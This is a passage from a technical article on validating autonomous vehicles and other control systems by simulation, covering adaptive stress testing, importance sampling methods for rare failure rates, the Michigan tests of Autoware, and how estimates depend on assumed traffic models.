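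Random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, AST caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, but nearly all followed one pattern. Warner and colleagues also tried a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples. They trained it on the most dangerous 30% of error sequences, generated new ones and trained it again. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and far more probable than AST's. In four of the nine, the lorry could not have braked in time, and the other five were failures of the planner.

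Maritime researchers have used AST to steer other ships towards a vessel with a collision-avoidance system. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, the system under test follows a simple written rule to slow down and turn to starboard, away from whichever ship poses the greatest risk. The tester controls two ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. Averaged over five training runs, the best method caused collisions in 67% of 100 traffic situations.

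The researchers then changed the system so that it turned to port. One trained tester had caused collisions in 68% of situations, but now did so in only 19%. After further training against both versions, it caused them in 55%. A tester trained on an old version can therefore make a repaired system look safer than it is, so developers who rerun a stress test after a repair need to retrain the tester as well.

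The likelihood term in this study favours small changes of course, which keeps the ships' paths smooth. Nobody fitted the term to recordings of real ships, so a "likely" collision here means one with gentle turns.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, base their likelihood on recorded traffic. They use a diffusion model of how groups of vehicles normally move, and steer its output towards collisions while penalising departures from normal traffic. In simplified form, they minimise

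danger score + λ × KL(steered traffic ‖ normal traffic),

where a lower danger score means that a run is closer to failure. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If a normally distributed quantity keeps its spread but its average shifts by k standard deviations, the divergence is k²/2. One shift of 4 therefore costs 8, and four independent shifts of 1.5 cost 4.5, the same as the jolt and the nudges.

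The tester chooses λ. A small value allows strange behaviour, and a large one keeps traffic close to normal but makes failures harder to find. Guo and colleagues also steer only the few vehicles most likely to affect the test car. They report 9% more collision failures than the strongest earlier method on one driving dataset and up to 21% more on another. The penalty keeps failures close to what the diffusion model has learned, but the model may be least accurate for the rare behaviour that matters most.

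### What the most likely failure is worth

A completed search returns the most probable failure it found, which may not be the most probable one that exists. In the taxiing study, with the limit at 3.5%, Julian and colleagues first gave the search two options at each step, full strength in either direction. They then gave it six options, including the original two. The first failure was still available, but the search returned a longer and less probable one. A tree search with a limited number of runs may stop at a local optimum. In the lorry test, AST also added errors to the right that were not needed for the collision and made the sequence less probable.

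Even the true optimum does not give the failure rate, and it may not belong to the most common kind of failure. Suppose the driving policy fails if any of four successive overestimates exceeds 4 metres, or if all four exceed 1.5 metres. The failing sequence with the highest probability density still consists of four nudges, each just above 1.5 metres. But a jolt above 4 metres occurs in about one sequence in 7,900, while four nudges above 1.5 metres occur in about one in 50,000. Jolts are about six times as common because the other three errors can take almost any value.

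The answer also depends on the disturbance model. If a smear on the lens causes the errors, one overestimate may last for all four steps. An overestimate above 1.5 metres then affects the whole sequence about once in 15 times, not once in 50,000. Warner and colleagues avoid measuring real sensors by treating their noise model as the largest error a specification allows. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the modelled one. However, limiting the size of each error does not limit how long the errors last.

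AST is usually defended as a way to show developers what to fix first, which is a reasonable use for it. An ordinary cut-in at 15 metres deserves attention before a very unusual one at 5 metres, even if nobody knows the exact rate of either. Lee and colleagues gave their results to the ACAS X developers for this purpose, with a judgement of how realistic each failure was. They judged some sudden manoeuvres to be even rarer than in the model, because real pilots receive early traffic alerts that were not simulated.

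Some evidence suggests that failures found this way can lead to safer driving. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a planner that generates 200 possible disturbance sequences at each step and accounts for the 40 most dangerous. The planner failed about 11 times in 130,000 simulations, significantly less often than a standard car-following model. The simulations used the same four scenarios that the failure generator was trained on, so the result does not show how the planner would handle other situations.

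A varied set of failures is more useful for setting priorities than thousands of copies of one failure. Warner and colleagues grouped AST's failures into three patterns of error, and replaying these patterns caused collisions in every scenario they tried. A developer can investigate three patterns more easily than 300 runs. But ranking patterns by their most probable example could put the nudges ahead of the jolts, which cause six times as many failures.

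## Estimating the probability of rare failures

To see that jolts cause more failures than nudges, a tester has to add up the probabilities of all failing sequences rather than find the most probable one. This took only a short calculation in the four-step example, but nobody can list all the failing sequences for a real policy in a simulator, so the tester has to estimate the total from a sample.

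### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest method, plain Monte Carlo, is to draw n runs at random from p(x) and use the share that fails as the estimate. Researchers call p(x) the naturalistic distribution when they have fitted it to recorded driving.

If the true failure rate is r, each run counts as 1 with probability r and as 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of r(1 − r). The share of failures in n independent runs therefore has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/n). Dividing by r gives the relative error, which for small r is about

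1/√(rn).

Estimating a failure rate r with a relative standard error of 10% takes about n = 100/r runs. The expected number of failures is rn, so the tester has to see about 100 failures, however rare they are. A policy that fails in one cut-in in a thousand needs 100,000 runs, and one that fails in one in a million needs 100 million, or 190 years of computing at one minute per run. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million takes only three million runs without a failure, under the 3/n rule.

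### Weighting the failures

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by sampling dangerous cases more often than they occur in reality, then weighting each run to correct for this. Suppose 10% of real cut-ins have a gap below 15 metres, and the tester makes them 50% of the sample. Each run with a short gap then gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and each run with a longer gap gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail, all with short gaps, the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.2/1,000 = 0.4%.

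In general, the tester draws from a distribution q(x), often called the proposal, and gives each run the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x). The estimate is the sum of the weights of the failing runs, divided by n. It is correct on average because, summing over all failing x,

r = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ q(x) × w(x).

The last expression is the average weight of a draw from q, with passing runs counted as zero. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any q that can produce every failure possible under p, but only as an estimate of the failure probability under the p that the tester assumed.

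The savings can be very large. Suppose the policy makes one error per cut-in when it estimates the gap, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and fails if it overestimates by more than 4.5 metres. This happens 3.4 times in a million, so plain sampling needs about 29 million runs for a 10% error. The tester can instead draw the errors from a normal distribution centred at 4.5. About half the runs then fail, and an error of x metres has the weight

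w(x) = exp(4.5²/2 − 4.5x).

A failure at 4.5 metres counts as about 1/25,000 of a failure, and one at 5 metres as about 1/237,000. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, derive the number of runs needed. For a 10% error it is

n = 100 × (M/r² − 1),

where M is the average squared weight, again with passing runs counted as zero. Here M/r² is 6.09, so n is about 509.

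The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real traffic. Every weight would then equal the failure probability r, so a single run would give the exact answer. Corso and colleagues point out that nobody can build this proposal, because doing so requires already knowing r. Practical methods try to approximate it.

### Three ways to approach the failures

**The cross-entropy method** adjusts a simple proposal distribution over several rounds. Falsification tools use it to shift the proposal towards scenarios with the lowest scores. To estimate a failure rate, the tester also weights each run by p(x)/q(x), the scenario's probability density in traffic divided by its density under the proposal. This weighting shifts the proposal towards failures that are common in traffic rather than the most extreme ones.

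In the example, the method could start with errors centred at zero. Almost none exceed 4.5 metres, so it moves the centre to the average of the largest 10%, which lie above 1.3 metres and average about 1.8. The largest 10% of the next batch lie above 3.0, and their weighted average, 3.3, becomes the new centre. In the third batch, more than 10% of the errors exceed 4.5, so the method can use the actual failures, and the centre settles at about 4.7.

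Zhao, Lam and colleagues used this method in an early study of cut-ins. They fitted distributions to 173,692 recorded lane changes in which the car behind was closing in. They tested a model of adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, not a learned controller. They report that each accelerated mile replaced about 2,800 miles of ordinary driving for conflicts (entering a zone close to the other car), 11,700 for crashes and 18,600 for injuries.

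Most of the speed-up for conflicts came from skipping the 7.6 miles that a car drives, on average, between lane changes of the kind simulated. Importance sampling contributed a factor of 16, reducing the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 with plain sampling to 364. The 364 excludes roughly 1,000 simulations used to search for a proposal. Importance sampling helps more with rarer events, which is why the factors for crashes and injuries are higher.

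Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, divides a rare failure into a chain of more common events. The tester runs a batch of ordinary cut-ins and finds the distance that only 10% of them fall below, say 20 metres. The tester then copies those runs, varies them slightly and keeps only variations that also fall below 20 metres, accepting them in proportion to their natural probability. The next threshold is the distance that 10% of the new batch falls below, and the process repeats until the threshold reaches 2 metres. If this takes six levels, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Estimating the rate with a 10% error would take about 32,000 runs instead of 100 million if the runs at each level were independent, but they are not quite independent because many are varied copies of the same few earlier runs.

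**Neural bridge sampling** replaces these hard thresholds with a gradual penalty. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, draw runs from a series of distributions proportional to

p(x) × exp(−β × margin),

where the margin is how far the run stays above the failure threshold, and zero if it fails. With β = 0 this is ordinary traffic. With β = 0.5, a run that passes by 4 metres keeps 14% of its natural density, and as β grows, only failures remain. The method also uses the slope of the score to move runs towards failure. A neural network reshapes neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more, which makes it easier to estimate the ratio between them. Multiplying these ratios, and the share of failures in the last batch, gives the failure rate.

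Sinha and colleagues gave each method the same budget of 50,000 to 100,000 simulations and repeated each estimate ten times. The table shows the typical relative error.

| System | Failure rate | Plain sampling | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Neural controller driving a car up a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 31% |
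| Racing policy A | 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing policy B | 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 35% |

In the hill-climbing task, splitting did worse than plain sampling because the failures lie in a thin, irregular region that is hard to explore with slight variations of earlier runs. The two racing policies, which are learned controllers that steer from images, have almost identical average scores of 903 and 899, but policy A fails more than twice as often. Neural bridge sampling could distinguish the two policies, although its errors of 35% to 48% are still too large to estimate either failure rate precisely.

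### Making traffic more dangerous

A single cut-in has only a few parameters, but on a drive through a town dozens of road users act at once. Making all of them aggressive would produce many crashes that have almost no relation to real traffic. In 2021, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and others introduced the naturalistic and adversarial driving environment, which changes the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time. A two-part study from October 2026 uses this environment to test a complete driving system. The first part, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* by Liu, Wang and colleagues, describes the method.

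At each time step, a traffic model gives the probability of every manoeuvre that each nearby vehicle might make. The software multiplies each probability by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash with the test car, then adds up the results for each vehicle to measure how critical it is. It makes the most critical vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves the other vehicles unchanged. If no manoeuvre could cause a crash, it changes nothing.

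Suppose a car in the next lane has a 0.1% chance of cutting in dangerously, and the software raises this to 10%. If the car cuts in, the software multiplies the run's weight by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. If it stays in its lane, the software multiplies the weight by 0.999/0.9 ≈ 1.11. Later in the run, the software raises another car's chance of braking hard from 1% to 10%. If that car brakes hard, the software multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. If the test car crashes after both events, the crash counts as 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of a crash.

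The test car's reactions are not known in advance, so the software uses a model of a human driver to estimate the chance of a crash. If a learned policy fails in situations that a human handles easily, the software will not make those situations more common. The estimated failure rate stays unbiased as long as those situations still have some chance of being sampled, but the method then finds these failures no faster than plain sampling.

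### The Michigan tests

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. The operational design domain (ODD) was city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day and in sunny or cloudy weather. They gave Autoware the true positions of other road users instead of camera or lidar data, so the results do not cover errors in perception.

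The first test resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills in 783 cases, each run three times. A single collision means the car fails that skill. For cut-ins, the researchers used 11,701 recorded examples to work out which gaps and closing speeds are realistic. They then graded each combination by how hard the test car would have to brake, left out the trivial and impossible ones, and drew more cases from the riskier combinations. Their formula for how much confidence a collision-free result supports depends on how far a pass in one case counts as evidence about similar cases.

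Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills and failed the other 8. The six it passed were responding to cut-ins, following a car, responding to a car that strays from the next lane, stopping for pedestrians at a crosswalk, passing a stopped car that partly blocks the lane, and obeying traffic lights. It was often overcautious and reacted too strongly in 81% of the cut-ins.

| Failed skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
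|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another car turns left across the test car's path | 99 | 56% |
| Another car enters the roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Test car turns right as another car approaches | 37 | 32% |
| Test car enters a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another car turns right in front of the test car | 72 | 3% |
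| Test car turns left across traffic | 91 | 3% |

The researchers chose the cases for their difficulty, so these percentages are not failure rates in traffic. The pass rule is also strict enough that Autoware failed the last skill because of 7 collisions in 273 runs.

The second test used the adversarial traffic to estimate Autoware's crash rate. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a route with junctions and roundabouts, among simulated drivers whose mistakes the researchers had adjusted to match crash statistics. After weighting, its crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles. Human drivers in Michigan have 3.00 crashes per million miles, so Autoware's rate was about 1,000 times as high.

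The laps also exposed faults that the researchers had not set out to test for. When another car edged into a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes replanned its path and then got stuck. Its developers fixed this after the researchers reported it. Autoware also kept taking its right of way when an aggressive driver was clearly not going to stop, and it stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light.

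Autoware crashed so often that its crash rate was easy to measure. Plain sampling would have needed about 33,000 simulated miles to see 100 crashes, compared with 33 million for a system as safe as a human driver. Importance sampling is more valuable for the safer system, but missing a type of failure would also distort that system's estimated crash rate more.

Liu and colleagues also ran small tests on the real Mcity track. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a robotic dummy car turning left in five cases and a dummy child stepping into the road in five others. It passed all ten. Even if these cases had been drawn at random from such situations, ten passes would rule out only failure rates above 26%. A Lincoln MKZ running Autoware drove several laps among virtual cars and had virtual collisions similar to those in the simulation. The researchers describe these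 track tests as a demonstration of the procedure, not a full assessment.

### Failures that the sampler never visits

Suppose the earlier policy, which fails if it overestimates the gap by more than 4.5 metres, also fails if it underestimates the gap by more than 3 metres, because it then brakes so hard that a lorry hits it from behind. The second failure is much more common, at 1,350 in a million, but a proposal centred at 4.5 has only about a 3 in 100 trillion chance of producing it in each run. After 509 runs, the tester will report a failure rate of 3.4 in a million, give or take 10%, when the true rate is about 400 times higher.

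When importance sampling misses a region of failures, an analyst cannot detect the mistake from the weights of the failing runs. The error bar measures only how much the observed failures vary, so it doesn't account for the missed ones. The estimate is still unbiased in theory because, over an extremely large number of runs, rare draws from the missed region would have very large weights and correct the average.

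*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can happen whenever a proposal covers only one of two such regions, and demonstrates it on a two-dimensional problem with a known answer. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found one region and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, while its apparent error was usually below 5%. Multilevel splitting underestimated the rate by 30% to 40%. A proposal with two normal distributions, one for each region, was accurate.

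A high share of failures therefore does not show that a proposal is good. The stress tester that Warner and colleagues trained on the lorry's planner almost always caused a collision, but nearly all the collisions happened in the same way. Used as the only proposal, it could give a stable estimate of the probability of that type of collision and miss other types of failure.

The theoretical remedy is to centre part of the proposal on the most probable failure in each region. Adaptive stress testing and falsification therefore have a second use, because the failures they find show where to put the centres. Before trusting an estimate, a tester can also calculate how often the proposal would produce something like each known failure.

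Arief and colleagues offer a more cautious method, which estimates an upper bound on the failure probability. It assumes that if one input causes a failure, every more extreme input does too. One passing run then shows that all milder inputs pass, and the method counts every input not yet shown to be safe as a failure. A neural network draws a smoother boundary around the region that might fail, so fewer centres are needed to cover it. The bound is valid if the assumption holds. It does not hold for the earlier policy that misses cars between 40 and 41 metres because of a reflection. That policy passes a cut-in at 25 metres but fails a milder one at 40 metres.

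### Weights over long runs

The weight of a long run is a product of one factor per time step. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016) faced this in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* when they moved from cut-ins, which are randomized once per run, to a lead car whose acceleration varies randomly at every step. They report that their method shortened tests by a factor of 300 to 100,000.

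Importance-sampling weights that multiply likelihood ratios over many steps can vary so widely that the estimate becomes unreliable. Suppose the tester shifts a normally distributed disturbance by half a standard deviation at every step, including steps that have no effect on whether the policy fails. Each irrelevant step multiplies the average squared weight by e^0.25, or about 1.28. Twenty of them raise the number of runs needed by a factor of about 150, and a hundred by about 70 billion. A hundred such steps together typically multiply the weight by about 4 in a million, although the average factor is exactly 1. Most campaigns would therefore produce an estimate that is far too low, and a rare, very large weight would raise it sharply.

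This is a good reason to change traffic only at critical moments, as the Michigan method does. At all other moments the factor is 1, so it adds no noise.

A simple check is the effective number of failures, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each failing run. If ten runs fail and one has 90% of the total weight, the effective number is 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that run. The tester can also repeat the whole procedure from different starting points, or use it to estimate the probability of a more common event, such as a gap below 5 metres, and compare the result with plain sampling. Large disagreements show that something is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence because every repetition may miss the same region.

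### Adaptive samplers and diffusion models

A more general protection is to keep drawing some runs from ordinary traffic. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) draws a share ε of its tests this way and the rest from starting states in which a surrogate, a neural network trained on a similar system, predicts failure. No importance weight can then exceed 1/ε, which is 5 if the share is 20%, and the tests can still reach every failure region.

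They also retrain the surrogate during testing so that it learns where the actual system fails. This raised its score for picking out failing states, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.12 to 0.59 in a navigation game, but only from 0.18 to 0.27 for a simulated walking robot. In a third task, a chase, the final score was 0.156 when 20% of the runs were ordinary ones and 0.127 when none were, because without them the tests concentrated on failures that the surrogate already recognised. None of the three tasks involved driving.

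A failure that the sampler can reach may still not appear in the test. If 100 of 500 runs come from ordinary traffic, the chance of seeing the policy underestimate the gap by more than 3 metres is only 13%. If such a run does appear, it has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 1%, with an error bar of similar size. That estimate is inaccurate, but the tester can at least see that something is wrong. If the 100 ordinary runs reveal no new kind of failure, the 3/n rule limits the combined rate of all unseen kinds to about 3%. Importance sampling can measure known failures to within a few in a million, but bounding the unknown ones takes as many ordinary runs as before, unless the tester makes an assumption about where they may lie.

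Better proposal distributions can still reduce uncertainty. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the levels of subset simulation with a mixture of proposals that adapts to several failure regions. In numerical examples, it was accurate for failure rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and its advantage over older methods grew as failures became rarer. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) combines a surrogate model with importance sampling for systems that may return only a pass or a fail, such as runway detectors for aircraft.

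Diffusion models can represent failure regions with complicated shapes. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), up to 21% of the sensor errors the model generated led to collisions. The researchers compared the generated failures with failures from plain sampling and measured a coverage of 0.80 in a scenario where the failures were widely scattered. The model missed a few very rare failures, in which cars steered oddly after the collision. These omissions may be harmless, but a tester could identify them only because plain sampling had already found the missed failures, and plain sampling would not be practical for a failure rate of one in a million.

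The usual error bar is also reliable only when the sample is large enough. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of runs, at a stated level of confidence. Such guarantees typically require a limit on the weights, which is another reason to keep a share of ordinary traffic in the sample.

*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion model on traffic situations together with the resulting runs, and multiplies its density by exp(βS), where the score S is higher for runs that look more like failures. This helps when a failure needs two rare things at once. If a dangerous situation occurs once in a thousand runs and leads to failure one time in a thousand, plain sampling finds on average one failure in a million runs,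 whereas the tilted model favours the combination directly. The paper uses the method to find failures and shows that the tilt is a form of importance sampling. However, the importance weights convert the results back to the diffusion model's probabilities, which match those of real traffic only if the model has learned them correctly.

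## How the estimate depends on the assumed traffic

An importance-sampling estimate is right on average only for the traffic distribution the tester assumed. If real traffic follows a different distribution, more runs bring the estimate closer to the wrong number.

Suppose a score x measures how severe a cut-in is, with higher values for shorter gaps and higher closing speeds. The tester assumes x is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the policy fails whenever x exceeds 4.5. As in the earlier example, the failure rate is 3.4 in a million, and 509 well-chosen runs give an estimate with a 10% error.

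| Real traffic | Failures per million cut-ins | Compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 3.4 | Equal |
| Standard deviation of 0.9 | 0.29 | One twelfth |
| Standard deviation of 1.1 | 21.5 | 6 times |
| Average higher by 0.3 | 13.3 | 4 times |
| One cut-in in 1,000 comes from drivers with twice the spread | 15.6 | Nearly 5 times |

The tester would report 3.4 in a million, with a sampling error of plus or minus 10%, in all five cases, because the runs, failures and weights are the same in each.

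### From the simulated rate to the real one

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, divide the gap between simulated and real risk into three errors. In simplified form, the real failure rate is below a limit θ if

simulated failure rate + sampling error + vehicle-model error + traffic-model error < θ.

The usual error bar covers only sampling error. It excludes vehicle-model error, which arises when the simulated physics or sensors differ from the real ones, and traffic-model error. Traffic-model error has several possible causes, so inferring a real rate from a simulated one requires several assumptions.

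| Premise | How it can fail | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign had enough runs | Few failures, or a failure region that the sampler missed | The error bar, with some plain sampling |
| The recordings determine the model's parameters | Too few recorded cut-ins | Refit the model to resampled recordings |
| The model has the right shape | Wrong tails, or variables wrongly treated as independent | Fit other shapes and compare the results |
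| The policy will drive in traffic like that in the recordings | Another city, country or year | Recordings from the new place |
| People drive around an automated car as they do around any other | They follow more closely or pull out sooner | Recordings made around automated cars |
| The simulated car behaves like the real one | Different physics or sensors | Track and road tests |

Conclusions from a campaign without failures depend on the same premises. If 3,000 random cut-ins all pass, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in the assumed traffic. If no kind of cut-in is more than twice as common on the road as in the assumed traffic, the limit for the road is 0.2%. Without some such assumption, the 3,000 passes set no limit for the road.

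### Input uncertainty

A different set of recordings would have produced slightly different parameters, and therefore a different failure rate. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, call this input uncertainty, and call the error from the limited number of runs simulation uncertainty. The two add up:

total variance = variance between refitted traffic models + average variance within one model.

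Input uncertainty can easily exceed simulation uncertainty. In the severity example, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the estimated failure rate by about a fifth. Keeping the input error to 10% would take about 25,000 recorded cut-ins, while 509 simulated ones are enough to do the same for the simulation error.

Huang and colleagues measure input uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates the collection of new data by resampling the old:

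1. Fit the traffic model to the recorded cut-ins and run the simulations once.
2. Draw a new set of the same size from the recorded cut-ins, so that some appear twice and others not at all, and refit the model.
3. Multiply the weight of each existing run by its density under the refitted model, divided by its density under the original one, and recalculate the failure rate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

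An ordinary bootstrap would repeat the simulations for every refitted traffic model. Reweighting the existing runs avoids this, because whether a particular cut-in causes a crash does not depend on how common that cut-in is.

The method was first tested by estimating how often a normally distributed variable is more than 5 standard deviations above its mean, which is known to be 0.29 times in a million. The whole procedure was repeated 10,000 times to count how often each 95% interval contained the true value.

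| Data points used to fit the model | Intervals with simulation uncertainty only | Intervals with input uncertainty | Average width of the latter, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% contain the truth | 94% | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 94% | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 19% | 95% | 0.22 |

With 100 data points, the correct interval is about 46 times as wide as the failure rate it describes. We can then learn almost nothing about that rate from the data, but the usual error bar would make the estimate look precise.

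Their vehicle example uses 12,304 cut-ins from a Michigan database in which the car cutting in was travelling at about 30 m/s. They tested the cruise control and automatic brakes from the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, with 100,000 accelerated runs. Including input uncertainty raised the upper limit on the crash rate by a factor of about 1.5. More runs narrowed the simulation interval but not the input interval, which only more recordings could narrow.

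The factor of 1.5 is probably too low, because the bootstrap treats the cut-ins as independent although the whole database comes from 98 cars. If some owners regularly drive on a crowded motorway or leave long gaps, each owner's cut-ins will resemble one another, and resampling whole cars instead of individual cut-ins would give a wider interval. The method also assumes that the chosen family of distributions contains the true one.

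### Tails and dependence

Every refit in a bootstrap uses the same family of distributions, so the interval does not account for the possibility that the family is wrong. Huang, Arief and colleagues fitted an exponential distribution to the inverse of the gap, whereas Zhao and colleagues had used a Pareto distribution for the same quantity, from the same database. If one cut-in in 1,000 has a gap below 10 metres, then one in a million has a gap below 5 metres under an exponential distribution, compared with one in 8,000 under a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.

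A single distribution fitted to traffic data mostly reflects ordinary driving, because nearly all the data come from it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) therefore divides the range into pieces and fits each one separately, so that the tail has its own parameters. It estimates 0.74 crashes per million cut-ins. Single and piecewise distributions gave similar estimates, but the paper compared them to measure how quickly each version converged, so the similarity is weak evidence that the shape of the tail does not matter.

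A separate fit still needs data in the tail. In the last row of the severity table, one cut-in in 1,000 comes from drivers with twice the usual spread. Among 25,000 recorded cut-ins, one or two scores would be more than 4 away from the average even without these drivers, and they would add one more on average. That is too few to detect them, but they raise the failure rate nearly fivefold. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) identifies this lack of knowledge about the tail as the main threat to rare-event estimates. The problem is worse for heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, in which extreme values are more common.

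Assuming that variables are independent can also change the estimate. The piecewise model treats gap and time to collision as independent within each band of speeds. Huang, Lam and Zhao (2017) fitted a joint distribution to the same database in *An Accelerated Testing Approach for Automated Vehicles with Background Traffic Described by Joint Distributions* and estimated 1.15 crashes per million cut-ins, about 1.5 times the piecewise model's estimate.

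The difference is larger than the sampling errors that the two papers report. It is one of the few available measurements of how an estimate changes with the traffic model, but the comparison is not controlled, because the joint model also has different tails. In the earlier example of 2,000 recorded cut-ins, ignoring dependence made the most dangerous combination too common. Here the model that allows dependence gives the higher crash rate, so a tester cannot assume that treating variables as independent is cautious.

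### Calibrating the Michigan traffic

Simulated drivers may crash at a different rate from real ones, even when their model is fitted to recorded driving. For the Michigan tests, Liu and colleagues therefore added human error and adjusted it to match crash statistics. They started from research that attributes 41% of crashes to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. At every time step, each simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses can cause dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and collisions at roundabouts.

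The calibration gives each type of error i a multiplier Iᵢ. A matrix A describes how much each error contributes to each type of crash k, so the predicted frequency of that crash type is

Rₖ = Aₖ₁I₁ + Aₖ₂I₂ + …

An optimiser chooses the multipliers that bring these frequencies closest to the real ones, keeping each multiplier between 0.5 and 2. The formula assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. This is only roughly true, because a crash that requires two drivers to make the same error at once becomes four times as likely. The researchers therefore rerun the simulation and repeat the fit. The limits apply to each round, so two rounds could quadruple an error's probability.

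After calibration, the simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The mix of crash types and locations was also close to that in Ann Arbor. This rules out gross errors, such as simulated drivers crashing ten times too often. But the researchers adjusted the model to match crash statistics, so agreement with those statistics is not an independent test. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic density, speeds or waiting times, and they describe simulating realistic human behaviour over long periods as an unsolved problem.

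Many different error models can also produce the same crash statistics. Suppose drivers make three kinds of error. Misjudging another car's speed causes half of all rear-end crashes and half of all junction crashes. Ignoring the car ahead causes the other rear-end crashes, and ignoring a crossing car causes the other junction crashes. One model multiplies the rate of misjudgement by 1.4 and the rates of both kinds of ignoring by 0.6, and another swaps these factors. Both leave the number and mix of crashes unchanged. If a policy avoids crashes with drivers who ignore other cars but not with those who misjudge speed, its crash rate is 2.3 times as high under the first model as under the second.

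The simulated traffic is calibrated to crashes between human drivers, but the test measures crashes with an automated car. A human driver might anticipate another driver's mistake that the policy would miss, or the reverse, and matching the total human crash rate does not show which. A two- or threefold error would not change the conclusion for Autoware, whose crash rate is about 1,000 times the human rate, but it would matter a great deal for a system that appeared to be 20% safer than a human driver.

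### Other places and other drivers

None of these studies repeated its estimate with traffic from another city or country. If the traffic differs only in the proportions of each type of scenario, a tester can reweight the existing runs. Suppose the policy fails in 4% of cut-ins with a gap below 15 metres and never in those with longer gaps. It then fails in 0.4% of all cut-ins in a city where 10% have gaps that short, and in 0.8% in a city where 20% do. The tester needs recordings from the second city but no new simulations. The number of cut-ins per kilometre may also differ, which would change the failure rate per kilometre.

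Reweighting cannot add situations that the first model never produced. Runs based on German motorway recordings contain no pedestrians crossing between parked cars, however the tester weights them. Drivers may also behave differently within the same range of gaps. If those in the second city signal less often or brake after cutting in, the 4% failure rate for short gaps no longer applies.

The estimate is also harder to make because the automated car may change the traffic around it. He et al. treat most of the surrounding drivers' behaviour as almost independent of the system under test. Where it does depend on the system, they suggest assuming the worst reasonable behaviour.

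The evidence on whether drivers adapt is mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews field studies in which people followed automated vehicles more closely than they followed human drivers. In one study, people also felt more comfortable behind the automated vehicle, a Chevy Bolt. Some of the studies also found longer times to collision, so the shorter distances were not necessarily more dangerous. The review notes that data collected by automated vehicles may be biased.

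How drivers behave around an automated vehicle seems to depend on what they know about it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) describes two studies in which drivers at junctions without traffic lights accepted shorter gaps in front of automated vehicles after being told how the vehicles would behave. Studies that gave no such information found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking with an oncoming vehicle. If expectations explain the difference, a traffic model fitted before deployment could become less accurate as people learn that robotaxis always brake. In the severity example, shifting the average by 0.3 standard deviations, which would hardly be noticeable in daily traffic, quadruples the failure rate.

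### Testing alternatives and bounding the worst case

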